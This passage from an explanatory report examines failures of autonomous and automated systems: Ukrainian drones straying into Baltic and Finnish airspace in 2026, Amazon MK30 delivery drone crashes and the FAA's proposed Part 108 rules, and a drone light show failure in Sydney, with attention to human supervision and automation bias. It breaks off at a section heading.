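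Better software doesn't necessarily make supervisors more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a recogniser makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches five. An improved version makes only four, but the supervisor trusts it more and catches only one. The number of wrong attacks falls from five to three, but the supervisor now catches a quarter of the mistakes instead of half.

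### Whether people would do better

People also make terrible mistakes when a machine is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots could reduce civilian casualties, and this case shows how. A machine doesn't get frightened or tired, or attack civilians out of anger, though people can program it to attack them.

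Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may make fewer mistakes than people do in the conditions its designers planned for. He worries about other conditions, where it can fail badly and keep failing. A low average error rate doesn't rule out such failures. In the example with 100 drones, halving the number of foggy days would make the drones twice as accurate as the pilots on average, but they would still make 100 wrong attacks on each foggy day.

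The Patriot's record doesn't settle whether people or machines are better at identifying targets either. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the crews would have shot down in Iraq if they had identified every target themselves, or how many missiles they would have let through. A fair comparison would have to test people and machines on the same cases, including rare and confusing ones, so the answer depends partly on how armies test their weapons.

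The best-known case of a person correcting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On 26 September 1983, a new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the system's satellites.

Petrov's success doesn't show that people are generally good at overruling machines, since the *Vincennes* crew did so wrongly. But unlike the Patriot crews, he had information from outside the system. He knew how a nuclear war would probably start, which gave him a reason to doubt the satellites. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no full picture of the airspace to compare with their screen. A person who supervises a drone by watching the same video as its software may be in a similar position, although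 they may still notice things the software misses.

The best level of supervision also depends on what the weapon is defending against. Hawley supports a high level of automation against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, because a person approving each shot would be overwhelmed. But when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, a person needs time to ask questions. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced both situations at once, with a weapon whose automatic mode was almost all or nothing.

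## Ukrainian drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2026

In March 2026, long-range Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia began coming down in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members that support Ukraine. Ukraine was attacking the Baltic ports from which Russia exports oil. Military Times reports that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory and that the routes to them pass over or near the Baltic states. The drones mostly followed routes that people had set before launch, so the main risk was an error in the software's estimate of the drone's position.

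### The crashes

The first drone crashed in southern Lithuania on 23 March. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) think it was probably heading for the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk, and say that Lithuanian radar did not detect it. Early on 25 March, another drone exploded in Latvia's Krāslava region. At 3:43 that morning, a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. The strike injured nobody and didn't affect the station's output.

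Four more crashed in south-eastern Finland in late March and April. All four were fixed-wing drones known as Vendettas, roughly two metres by two, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery* reports that the Finnish Air Force first mistook one for an AN-196, a Ukrainian drone with a 6.7-metre wingspan. Each Vendetta carried a few kilograms of explosive. One blew up when it hit trees, and the authorities destroyed the other three. Defence24 puts their range at about 700 kilometres, and a Finnish colonel said they couldn't have reached Finland from Ukraine. Investigators later concluded that they did come from Ukraine, but could not establish exactly where they were launched.

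The most serious incident was in Latvia on 7 May, when two drones hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. They damaged four storage tanks and started a small fire, as Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. The tanks were empty, and nobody was hurt.

On 19 May, a NATO jet shot down one of these drones over Estonia for the first time. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says Romanian F-16s were on a training flight when the drone crossed from Russia. A pilot identified it by sight, and the jets brought it down with one missile at 12:14 p.m.

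By December, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace that year. Six had fallen on its territory, including the one the jet shot down. In ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), the defence minister, Martin Herem, compares these numbers with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% are known to have strayed into Estonia, most of them for only a few minutes.

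The true number is probably higher, because Estonia's radars detect objects flying below 100 metres only intermittently. Latvia has similar trouble. On 24 October, people in its Alūksne district found the wreckage of a drone that had probably arrived six days earlier, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews.

### Whether any of them chose their targets

Herem says that planners programme the drones' flight paths around terrain and likely air defences. The drones therefore follow a pre-programmed route for most of the flight, but they could still use software to search for a target at the end.

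Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for unmanned systems, suggested that target-seeking software could explain why both drones hit the same point in Rēzekne. Long-range drones can "look for" the targets they have been programmed to find, he said in European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). The tanks at the crash site look like oil tanks in Russia. This is one possible explanation, and no official has confirmed it.

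Two pre-programmed drones with the same target coordinates and the same navigation error would also come down in the same place. But it would then be a coincidence that they came down at an oil depot, which makes Kairišs's suggestion tempting.

Schifrin and Kopelev's *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* reports that some European officials had wondered whether the drones were autonomous and had chosen the wrong targets. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, replied in a television interview that the two drones examined "were found not to be those type of drones" and that the other findings were classified. An examination of the drones is better evidence of whether they were autonomous than the place where they landed, although outsiders can't check it.

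Ukraine does have drones with more autonomy. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), the country's defence ministry says it has put artificial intelligence into its "middle strike" drones to navigate without reliable GPS and identify targets in the last phase of flight. Nobody has shown that any of the stray drones carried this software.

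A lost drone that only follows a route will probably land in a field, forest or lake. Of the six that fell in Estonia, only the one at Auvere is reported to have hit a structure. A lost self-targeting drone would search for something that resembled its target, and a Latvian oil tank looks much like a Russian one. Better target recognition could therefore turn a harmless navigation error into an unintended attack.

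### How jamming and spoofing mislead a drone

A drone on a set route repeatedly uses satellite signals to compare its position with where it should be, then steers to correct the difference. If jamming blocks those signals and the drone has to rely on its own sensors, small errors grow with distance because nothing corrects them.

A drone whose heading is wrong by a constant 1 degree will be about 17 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres (1,000 × sin 1°). Wind can push it further off course. A drone flying at a hypothetical 150 kilometres an hour in a crosswind of 20 kilometres an hour drifts 20 kilometres sideways every hour if its software doesn't account for the wind.

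| Uncorrected error | Off course after 200 km | Off course after 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Heading wrong by 1 degree | 3.5 km | 17 km |
| Heading wrong by 3 degrees | 10 km | 52 km |
| Crosswind of 20 km/h | 27 km | 133 km |

An error of 3 degrees over the whole flight could thus take a drone aimed at Ust-Luga to Auvere. But if the drone lost its satellite fix only for the last 200 kilometres, the same error would take it just 10 kilometres off course, so something else would have to push it further. The Finnish authorities blamed a combination of strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*).

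Spoofing makes the software steer the drone off course while trying to correct an error that doesn't exist.

A drone could be flying north through Russia, 20 kilometres east of the Estonian border, when a spoofer makes its receiver report a position 30 kilometres too far east. The software would steer the drone west until the reported position matched the route. The drone would then be 10 kilometres inside Estonia, but its records would show it on course.

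Software can reject a position that suddenly jumps 30 kilometres, since no drone moves that fast. A false position that gradually drifts from the true one is harder to detect. Comparing the ground below with stored images might reveal the error, but a drone over the Gulf of Finland sees little but water.

Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, says Russia reportedly protects important sites with networks of small jammers, some on mobile phone masts. Each jammer covers a radius of about 25 kilometres, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*. A drone flying through such an area would presumably come within range of one jammer after another.

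Jamming and spoofing can also cause common-cause failures, in which one disturbance affects several drones. The 39 drones that entered Estonia arrived on only 12 days, an average of more than three on each of those days. This fits a shared disturbance but doesn't prove one, because Ukraine sends its drones in large groups, so some days would have had many strays anyway.

### Deliberate redirection, side effect or planning error

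Ukraine says Russia sends the drones into NATO countries on purpose. After the Rēzekne crash, its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also used the word "deliberately", according to Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe*. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* reports that Ukrainian intelligence has data confirming this. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet, but Ukraine has an obvious reason to blame Russia for where Ukrainian warheads land.

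Others think the drones stray as a side effect of Russia's defences. TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia after Russian GPS jamming* quotes Colonel Ants Kiviselg, the head of Estonian military intelligence, on a crash in August 2025. He said that Russia was jamming signals to protect its own infrastructure and wasn't specifically targeting Estonia or NATO. The Finnish findings also suggest this, because the authorities mentioned jamming and wind but not spoofing. Jamming can make a drone lose its way, but it can't direct it to a chosen country.

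Ukraine may also have made mistakes. Herem lists human or technical error in a drone's settings as a possible cause, alongside Russian jamming and gunfire. One drone flew over Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia on 11 November, and Herem says nobody has a substantiated explanation for why it left its course. A correctly programmed route can still be a poor choice if it leaves little room for error. Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister in May, told the Associated Press that Estonia had always asked Ukraine to keep its routes "as far from the NATO territory as possible".

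Russia claims that the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace. The Baltic states and Ukraine deny this. According to the Russian news site Gazeta.ru, Russia's defence ministry said it had detected six drones over Latvia on the night of the Rēzekne crash, and that five disappeared near the city while the sixth crossed into Russia. Latvia counted three drones, all arriving from Russia. Herem sees no reason to doubt Ukraine's denial, because so few of the drones enter Estonia and most leave so quickly.

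Wreckage can reveal who made a drone and what it carried, but Estonian investigators who examined the August 2025 crash could not establish the drone's exact route or whose actions had brought it to Estonia. ComplexDiscovery reports that prosecutors closed the case because they would have needed Russia's help to get further evidence. Herem says the parts recovered since then can't disprove Ukraine's account of its drones' routes.

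A surviving flight computer with a record of false satellite positions would be strong evidence of spoofing. It wouldn't show intent, because spoofing meant to push drones away from the port of Ust-Luga could leave the same record as spoofing meant to push them into Estonia. Intercepted orders would be better evidence of intent, as would false positions that repeatedly led drones across the border when another direction would have protected the port equally well.

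The most likely explanation for most of the crashes seems to be a side effect of Russian defences, made worse by long routes close to the border. If Russia were trying hard to send drones into Estonia, more than 39 out of thousands would probably have arrived. Russia may still have redirected some of them, and it has had little reason to stop something that causes its opponents so much trouble.

### What followed far from the crash sites

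The Rēzekne crash hurt nobody but brought down Latvia's government within a week. Potapkin (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* that many people in the city received no warning until they could see and hear the drones. Officials first said that the military had not fired because it wanted to protect civilians, but the head of the armed forces later admitted that its sensors had not detected the first drone. Defence minister Andris Sprūds resigned on 10 May. His party then withdrew its support from the coalition, and prime minister Evika Siliņa announced her resignation on 14 May.

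The coalition was already in trouble, so the two drones were not the only cause of the government's fall. Its parties had been arguing about a loan to the national airline, and in April Sprūds survived a parliamentary vote on his removal by 50 votes to 43. In its own inquiry, the army found some shortcomings but punished nobody, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026).

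Some of the widest disruption followed alerts in which no drone was found. Helsinki's airport stopped traffic for three hours on 15 May after a warning of suspected drones. Four days later, an alert in eastern Latvia halted trains and interrupted school exams, but the authorities found no evidence that a drone had entered the country. A Reuters report carried by Japan Today covers both incidents. Rēzekne's schools had also closed after the 7 May crash, and Lithuania's leaders went to a bunker beneath parliament during another alert.

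Late warnings had helped bring down a government, so officials had good reason to issue the next warning early. But each false alarm also does harm, and people may take later warnings less seriously.

Russia used the crashes to threaten its neighbours. On 19 May, its foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were already at Latvian bases. It said the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known and that NATO membership would not protect the country from retribution. Latvia's president called the claims a lie. In April, Finland's security service had reported that Russian media were falsely claiming Finland had allowed launches from its territory, according to European Pravda's *Finnish security service* (2026).

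The crashes also strained relations between Ukraine and its supporters. Poland's defence minister said publicly that Ukraine "must be more precise". Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, worried that repeated incidents would reduce public support for Ukraine. But the governments continued to blame Russia and to defend Ukraine's right to attack it. The accidents also brought the Ukrainian and Latvian militaries closer together. Ukraine apologised and offered its own experts, and in June Latvia signed an agreement that included deploying Ukrainian drone specialists, according to Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution*.

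### Whether a stray drone could start a war

None of these crashes came close to starting a war. After the March incidents, no Baltic government signalled it would invoke NATO's Article 4, under which members consult about a threat, or Article 5, under which they defend each other. Latvia also saw no reason to invoke Article 4 after the Rēzekne incident. Estonia's military commander, Andrus Merilo, said his forces would not engage a drone if there was "even the slightest risk" of the effects spilling over into Russia. Herem says Russia also avoids firing in Estonia's direction.

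Governments could show restraint fairly easily in these cases because the drones belonged to a friendly country and killed nobody, and there were days to investigate. According to ComplexDiscovery, former Latvian defence official Mārtiņš Vargulis asks what would happen if a diverted drone killed civilians in a school. Investigators might need several days to identify the drone and determine whether someone had misdirected it, while the public demanded a response. Poland and Lithuania have also warned that Russia could collect fallen Ukrainian drones and use them to stage an attack on a NATO member.

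A government could use even a harmless crash as a pretext for an attack, and Russia's threats against Latvia show how this might begin. Such a war would be deliberate, whereas an accidental war would require each side to misread the other and respond before discovering the mistake.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Its wargame was set in a future East Asian crisis that pitted China against the United States and its allies, with autonomous weapons in wide use. Human players controlled the countries' forces and could set how much their machines did without permission. Some used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

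This evidence is suggestive but limited. RAND called the work exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would really happen. The players were also imagining how future machines would behave, so the result depends partly on the game's assumptions.

Machines did some of the flying in the Baltic region, but people decided how to respond. The Romanian pilot looked at the drone before the jets fired, and ministers could wait for investigators before deciding whom to blame. The crashes are therefore consistent with the wargame. Autonomous drones that stray across a border may be fairly safe as long as the people on the other side have time to think, and more dangerous if those people also let machines decide how to respond.

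Jon Gruen, the chief executive of the American company Fortem Technologies, told the Wilson Center that the future is "fully autonomous drones on guard at the border". The Latvian company Origin Robotics is more cautious. Its interceptor flies to its target by itself, but an operator must decide whether it attacks.

An incident on 1 September shows why the decision whether to fire can matter. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that flew towards the Estonian border city of Narva during a Ukrainian attack on Russia. Estonia activated its ground defences and Turkish jets took off, but nobody fired, and the drone turned back before it reached the border. An autonomous interceptor sent to stop it on its approach would have had to attack it over Russia.

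## Amazon's delivery drone crashes

Between 2024 and 2026, six Amazon delivery drones had accidents in the United States that involved no jamming or spoofing. Two cut power to their own propellers in mid-air after a software update. Two hit a crane that had gone up after the morning's check for obstacles, and two flew into cables as they climbed away from customers' homes. Nobody was injured. The first four are the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looked into them.

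### What the software decides

All six drones were MK30s, which weigh just under 80 pounds (36 kilograms) without a parcel. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies on its wings at up to 73 miles an hour, and drops its parcel from about 13 feet.

People plan the route and choose the address. Software flies the route, checks for obstacles and detects when the drone has landed. It can also abandon a flight and make what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology point out in ScienceAlert that a pilot would normally choose the landing site and weigh the danger to people below, tasks now left to the aircraft.

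A pilot monitors the MK30, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, so a human nominally supervises the flight. But at full speed, a pilot who took three seconds to react to an obstacle would need more than 320 feet of warning. Marcie Langelier of the US Navy described the same problem at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018). Radio and processing delays left too little time for anyone on the ground to react, so the Navy decided to put collision avoidance on board its Triton surveillance drone, and the operator would learn of the manoeuvre afterwards.

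### Two falls in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. An MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet (66 metres), shut off all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg, explains that the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had given false readings. Because of these readings, the software registered each drone as landed and turned off its propellers.

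The NTSB record copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain. Bloomberg, citing other NTSB documents, said the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, and DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025) says light rain was falling. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

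The update is therefore well established as the cause, but it is doubtful that it was raining. If the day was dry, the fault is arguably more worrying, because Amazon couldn't have avoided it by grounding the drones in wet weather.

A remote supervisor could not have saved the first drone. A fall from 66 metres takes about 3.7 seconds (√(2 × 66 ÷ 9.8), ignoring air resistance), and the height on the supervisor's screen may have come from the same faulty readings. The second drone fell four minutes later, which might have been enough time to land it safely if somebody had suspected that both drones had the same fault.

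### How an update breaks something that worked

Test results apply only to the tested version of the software. An update can change how one part behaves, and other parts may depend on the old behaviour in ways that nobody wrote down.

Suppose a drone's software declares a landing whenever the lidar reads less than one foot for half a second. The software ignores weak reflections at first, but engineers find that it has trouble detecting dark tarmac, so they update it to count them. It now measures tarmac correctly and passes every test they designed for it. Then a drone flies through dust at 200 feet, the dust just below the sensor reflects a little light, and the software declares a landing. The engineers did not change the landing rule, so they had no obvious reason to retest it.

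Dust interfered with the altitude sensors on Amazon's MK30 drone. The company discovered the problem after it began flying the drone in the Arizona desert, and stopped deliveries from January to April 2025 to address it. Amazon said the December crashes weren't the "primary reason" for the pause.

Repeating all the tests after each software update is slow when a fault is rare. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs on fewer than one flight in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 flights without the fault. That would take 600 days at a test range that manages a hypothetical 50 flights a day, but only five days for Amazon's delivery fleet, at nearly 6,000 flights a day. A company that updates its software every few weeks will therefore probably find its rarest faults during customer deliveries rather than in testing.

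A backup that works differently can catch a fault that testing missed. Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* says Amazon left them off the MK30. If a lidar wrongly reports a landing on one flight in 10,000, and a switch sticks in the "landed" position on one flight in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both will wrongly report a landing on only one flight in 10 million. At 6,000 flights a day, adding the switch would reduce falls from one about every two days to one about every four and a half years. A second lidar running the same software would add much less protection, because an update could cause the same error in both, as it did in two drones within four minutes.

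Amazon rejects this criticism. In Futurism's *Droning On*, a spokesperson calls it "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. Switches can also fail. If the software needed signals from both the switch and the lidar before shutting down, a jammed switch could leave six propellers spinning after an emergency landing in someone's garden. But nothing would have pressed the switch at 217 feet, so a working one would very likely have prevented these two falls if the software had required both signals.

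### A crane that went up after the morning scan

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The times below come from the NTSB's factual reports, which NTSB Reports copied in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A truck-mounted crane arrives at a building site |
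| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and see no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |
| About midday | Ground crews' next scan is due |

The crews scanned twice a day, and the crane had not yet been raised at the 06:58 scan. A stored map shows only what was there at the last scan. With about five hours between scans, an obstacle that goes up at a random moment stays off the map for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut that average to 30 minutes and would have caught this crane, but they could still miss one that went up ten minutes before a flight.

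That leaves the drone's own sensors. Amazon says the MK30 can detect and avoid obstacles that are missing from satellite images, such as clotheslines. Yet the first drone held its heading and altitude until its data stopped, when it was less than a second and a half from the crane at full speed. Either its sensors didn't detect the boom or the software didn't react in time. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 feet in its last four seconds. It was flying east and its last position was past the crane, so it had probably already hit the boom and was falling, though FLYING says this is unclear.

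The reported heights also conflict. The planned route was at about 200 feet and the crane operator put the top of the crane at 197 feet, so the drones would have just cleared it. But the operator estimated that they struck it at 150 to 165 feet. Either this estimate is wrong or the drones were lower than their records show. The NTSB's factual reports don't establish which, and they don't give a probable cause.

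A remote supervisor probably couldn't have saved the first drone, since nobody at Amazon knew about the crane. The second crash is harder to excuse, because that drone left the depot more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped and flew the same way. The crane operator, meanwhile, had stopped work and was inspecting the damage from the first collision. A rule against sending another drone along a route until somebody knows what happened to the last one would have prevented the second crash without better sensors.

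Amazon's internal review found no problem with the drones or their technology, according to HeadTopics' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Michigan garage after dropping off shampoo*. The company still added inspections for cranes and other moving obstructions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, said that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". The association's view is more convincing, even if every part worked as designed, because the design relied on a map that could be hours out of date.

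### Cables above the garden

Later accidents happened closer to homes. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away after a delivery. It made a safe contingency landing with some damage to its propellers. The NTSB judged the incident too minor to investigate.

A year later, the same kind of collision ended worse. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to Jim Brennan's home in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the drone then rose into a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and fell onto the garage next door. Brennan saw that the drone was under the wire before it began to climb, but had no way to stop it. The pilot monitoring the flight might have been able to stop it, but may have been unable to see the wire.

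Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, told WXYZ that some places "aren't mapped well enough" for low flight and suggested adding more detection equipment to the drone. Thin cables are hard to map and see, and they hang at the height where a delivery drone has to hover.

In a February 2025 test at Pendleton, Amazon rehearsed problems that could arise around a delivery spot. Employees put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

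The NTSB had not decided by 23 November whether to investigate the Huntington Woods crash. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says that the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, are investigating.

### From the pilot to the company

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under the FAA's 2016 Part 107 rules. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot, or a chain of observers, must keep the drone in view unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. The rules also make a person responsible, and according to DRONELIFE, even a waiver for a whole company's flights had to be in the name of one employee, who became liable.

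Amazon's Tolleson drones flew under Part 135, which covers charter and small cargo airlines and already places duties on the company. Amazon was exempt from some of its requirements. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would set standard rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, at or below 400 feet. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls the proposal's approach a "corporate responsibility model", because the main duty to fly safely and follow the rules would fall on the organisation.

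Part 108 was not final in early December 2026. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline as 7 December. The final text is not public, but in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said it would closely follow the proposal.

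The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two supervisory jobs at companies with larger or riskier operations. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and staff training, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and step in if necessary. Neither job would require a pilot's certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* says that one person could sometimes oversee a whole fleet, though the FAA would judge case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once.

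Coordinators would give the software high-level commands rather than steer. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups object because this rules out flying by hand. The objection is reasonable for a drone that slowly inspects a bridge, where a pilot has time to take over. It is weaker for the MK30, because flying by hand would have helped little in a four-second fall or with a crane that nobody knew was there.

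It makes sense to hold the company responsible for these crashes, because it decided on both the software update and the twice-daily scan. Blaming whoever was watching the screen would make that person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The risk of holding the company responsible is that a coordinator with no certificate to lose, and no professional standing outside the company, may find it harder to refuse to launch.

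Part 108 would require operators to report much more. They must now report serious injuries and damage of more than $500 to property other than the drone. The new rules would keep a $500 threshold for property damage and add unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, and each drone's flight hours. Companies would then have to report an incident like the one in Waco even if the cable were undamaged. Manufacturers would also have to keep records of design changes, which should help investigators trace a fault to a particular update.

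The proposal would require drones to detect and avoid "cooperating" aircraft, meaning those that broadcast their position. This requirement would not cover the cranes and cables involved in these accidents, because they don't broadcast. Operators would have a general duty to identify and reduce hazards along their routes, so avoiding a crane would still depend largely on how often a company chose to look for one.

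The FAA's fact sheet doesn't mention liability for damage. A company's duty to the regulator doesn't by itself determine who pays for a damaged roof, so the homeowner would presumably still rely on ordinary state law or the company's goodwill. In Waco, Amazon paid to repair the cable.

### Crashes, flights and car journeys

Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day and have made hundreds of thousands in 2026. It hopes they will deliver 500 million packages a year by 2030. The table shows how many crashes there would be at different hypothetical crash rates.

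| Crash rate | Crashes a year at 6,000 flights a day | Crashes a year at 500 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 22 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 50 |

Counting the Huntington Woods crash, Amazon's drones have crashed at least once in fewer than a million deliveries this year. The real rate may be higher, because WXYZ's sources say this wasn't the first emergency in Michigan, though Amazon hasn't confirmed that. It may also be lower, because a single crash could be bad luck. Part 108's fuller reporting would make a proper estimate possible by counting both flight hours and failures.

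Even with a few hundred crashes a year, the drones might save lives overall if they replaced enough driving. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If 500 million deliveries a year each replaced a customer's six-mile round trip to a shop, they would remove 3 billion miles of driving and prevent about 36 deaths a year. At one crash per million flights, the drones would crash 500 times a year, so they would save more lives than they took as long as fewer than about one crash in 14 killed somebody.

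The case is much weaker if the drones replace vans. Suppose a van delivers 150 parcels on a 60-mile round, or 0.4 miles per parcel. Taking 500 million parcels off vans would prevent only two or three deaths a year, so the drones would save lives overall only if fewer than one crash in 200 killed someone. Brennan's family had expected a truck to bring the shampoo. Some drone deliveries may replace no journey at all, because people who can get shampoo in seven minutes may stop waiting to order until they need several things.

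None of the six accidents hurt anyone, which is encouraging, but six are too few to rule out a risk of one in 200. Logan Coomes, whose garage the drone hit, hadn't ordered anything. He asked what would have happened on a summer night with children in the garden.

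## Failures of drone light shows in Sydney and Orlando

In Oregon, one faulty update brought down two of Amazon's drones in four minutes. A light show puts hundreds of nearly identical drones in the air at once, so one fault can bring down far more. These drones have very little autonomy. Each follows a pre-programmed list of timed positions and colour changes.

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on a Melbourne show that failed in July 2023, describes how the drones were kept apart. The 500 drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so each had to be in exactly the right place at the right time. Because ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, a fixed receiver on the ground supplied corrections that let the drones find their positions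 to within centimetres.

A pilot and a copilot supervised all 500 drones. The pilot could stop the show, so a human was on the loop for the show as a whole, but nobody could rescue each drone individually. If 100 drones went wrong at the same time and the pilot needed a hypothetical five seconds for each, the pilot would take more than eight minutes to get to the last one.

### Eighty-nine drones in Sydney Harbour

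On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay in Sydney for the 7:30 p.m. show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Soon afterwards, 89 of them came down, 83 in the water and six on the boardwalk (DroneXL, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

Skymagic, the British company that ran the Sydney show, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. In its statement, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the company said some drones lost positional accuracy and began failsafe landings. The pilots then stopped the fleet in mid-air, checked that it was stable and brought the unaffected drones back.

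Skymagic's phrase for the failure is ambiguous, though many people have called it radio interference. The phrase could mean that an outside signal interfered or that something changed in the drones' own radio channel. *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026) reports the second. The head of the state tourism agency said there had been no deliberate interference, according to Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour*. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation, which it expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. It filed the accident under data-link problems, but this classification is not a finding about the cause.

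A radio problem could have made the drones' position estimates inaccurate by drowning out the satellite signals or by blocking the corrections from the ground. Without the corrections, a drone would still have a rough estimate of its position, but the error could be larger than the distance to its neighbour. This explanation fits Skymagic's description well, though it is only an inference.

Skymagic also said no drone left the show's safety boundary. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* thought some drones were well outside their flying zone, and said one fell within metres of people. A drone could have fallen that close to people without leaving the safety boundary if the boundary ran close to the wharf where they were working.

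### Why 89 failures at once point to a shared cause

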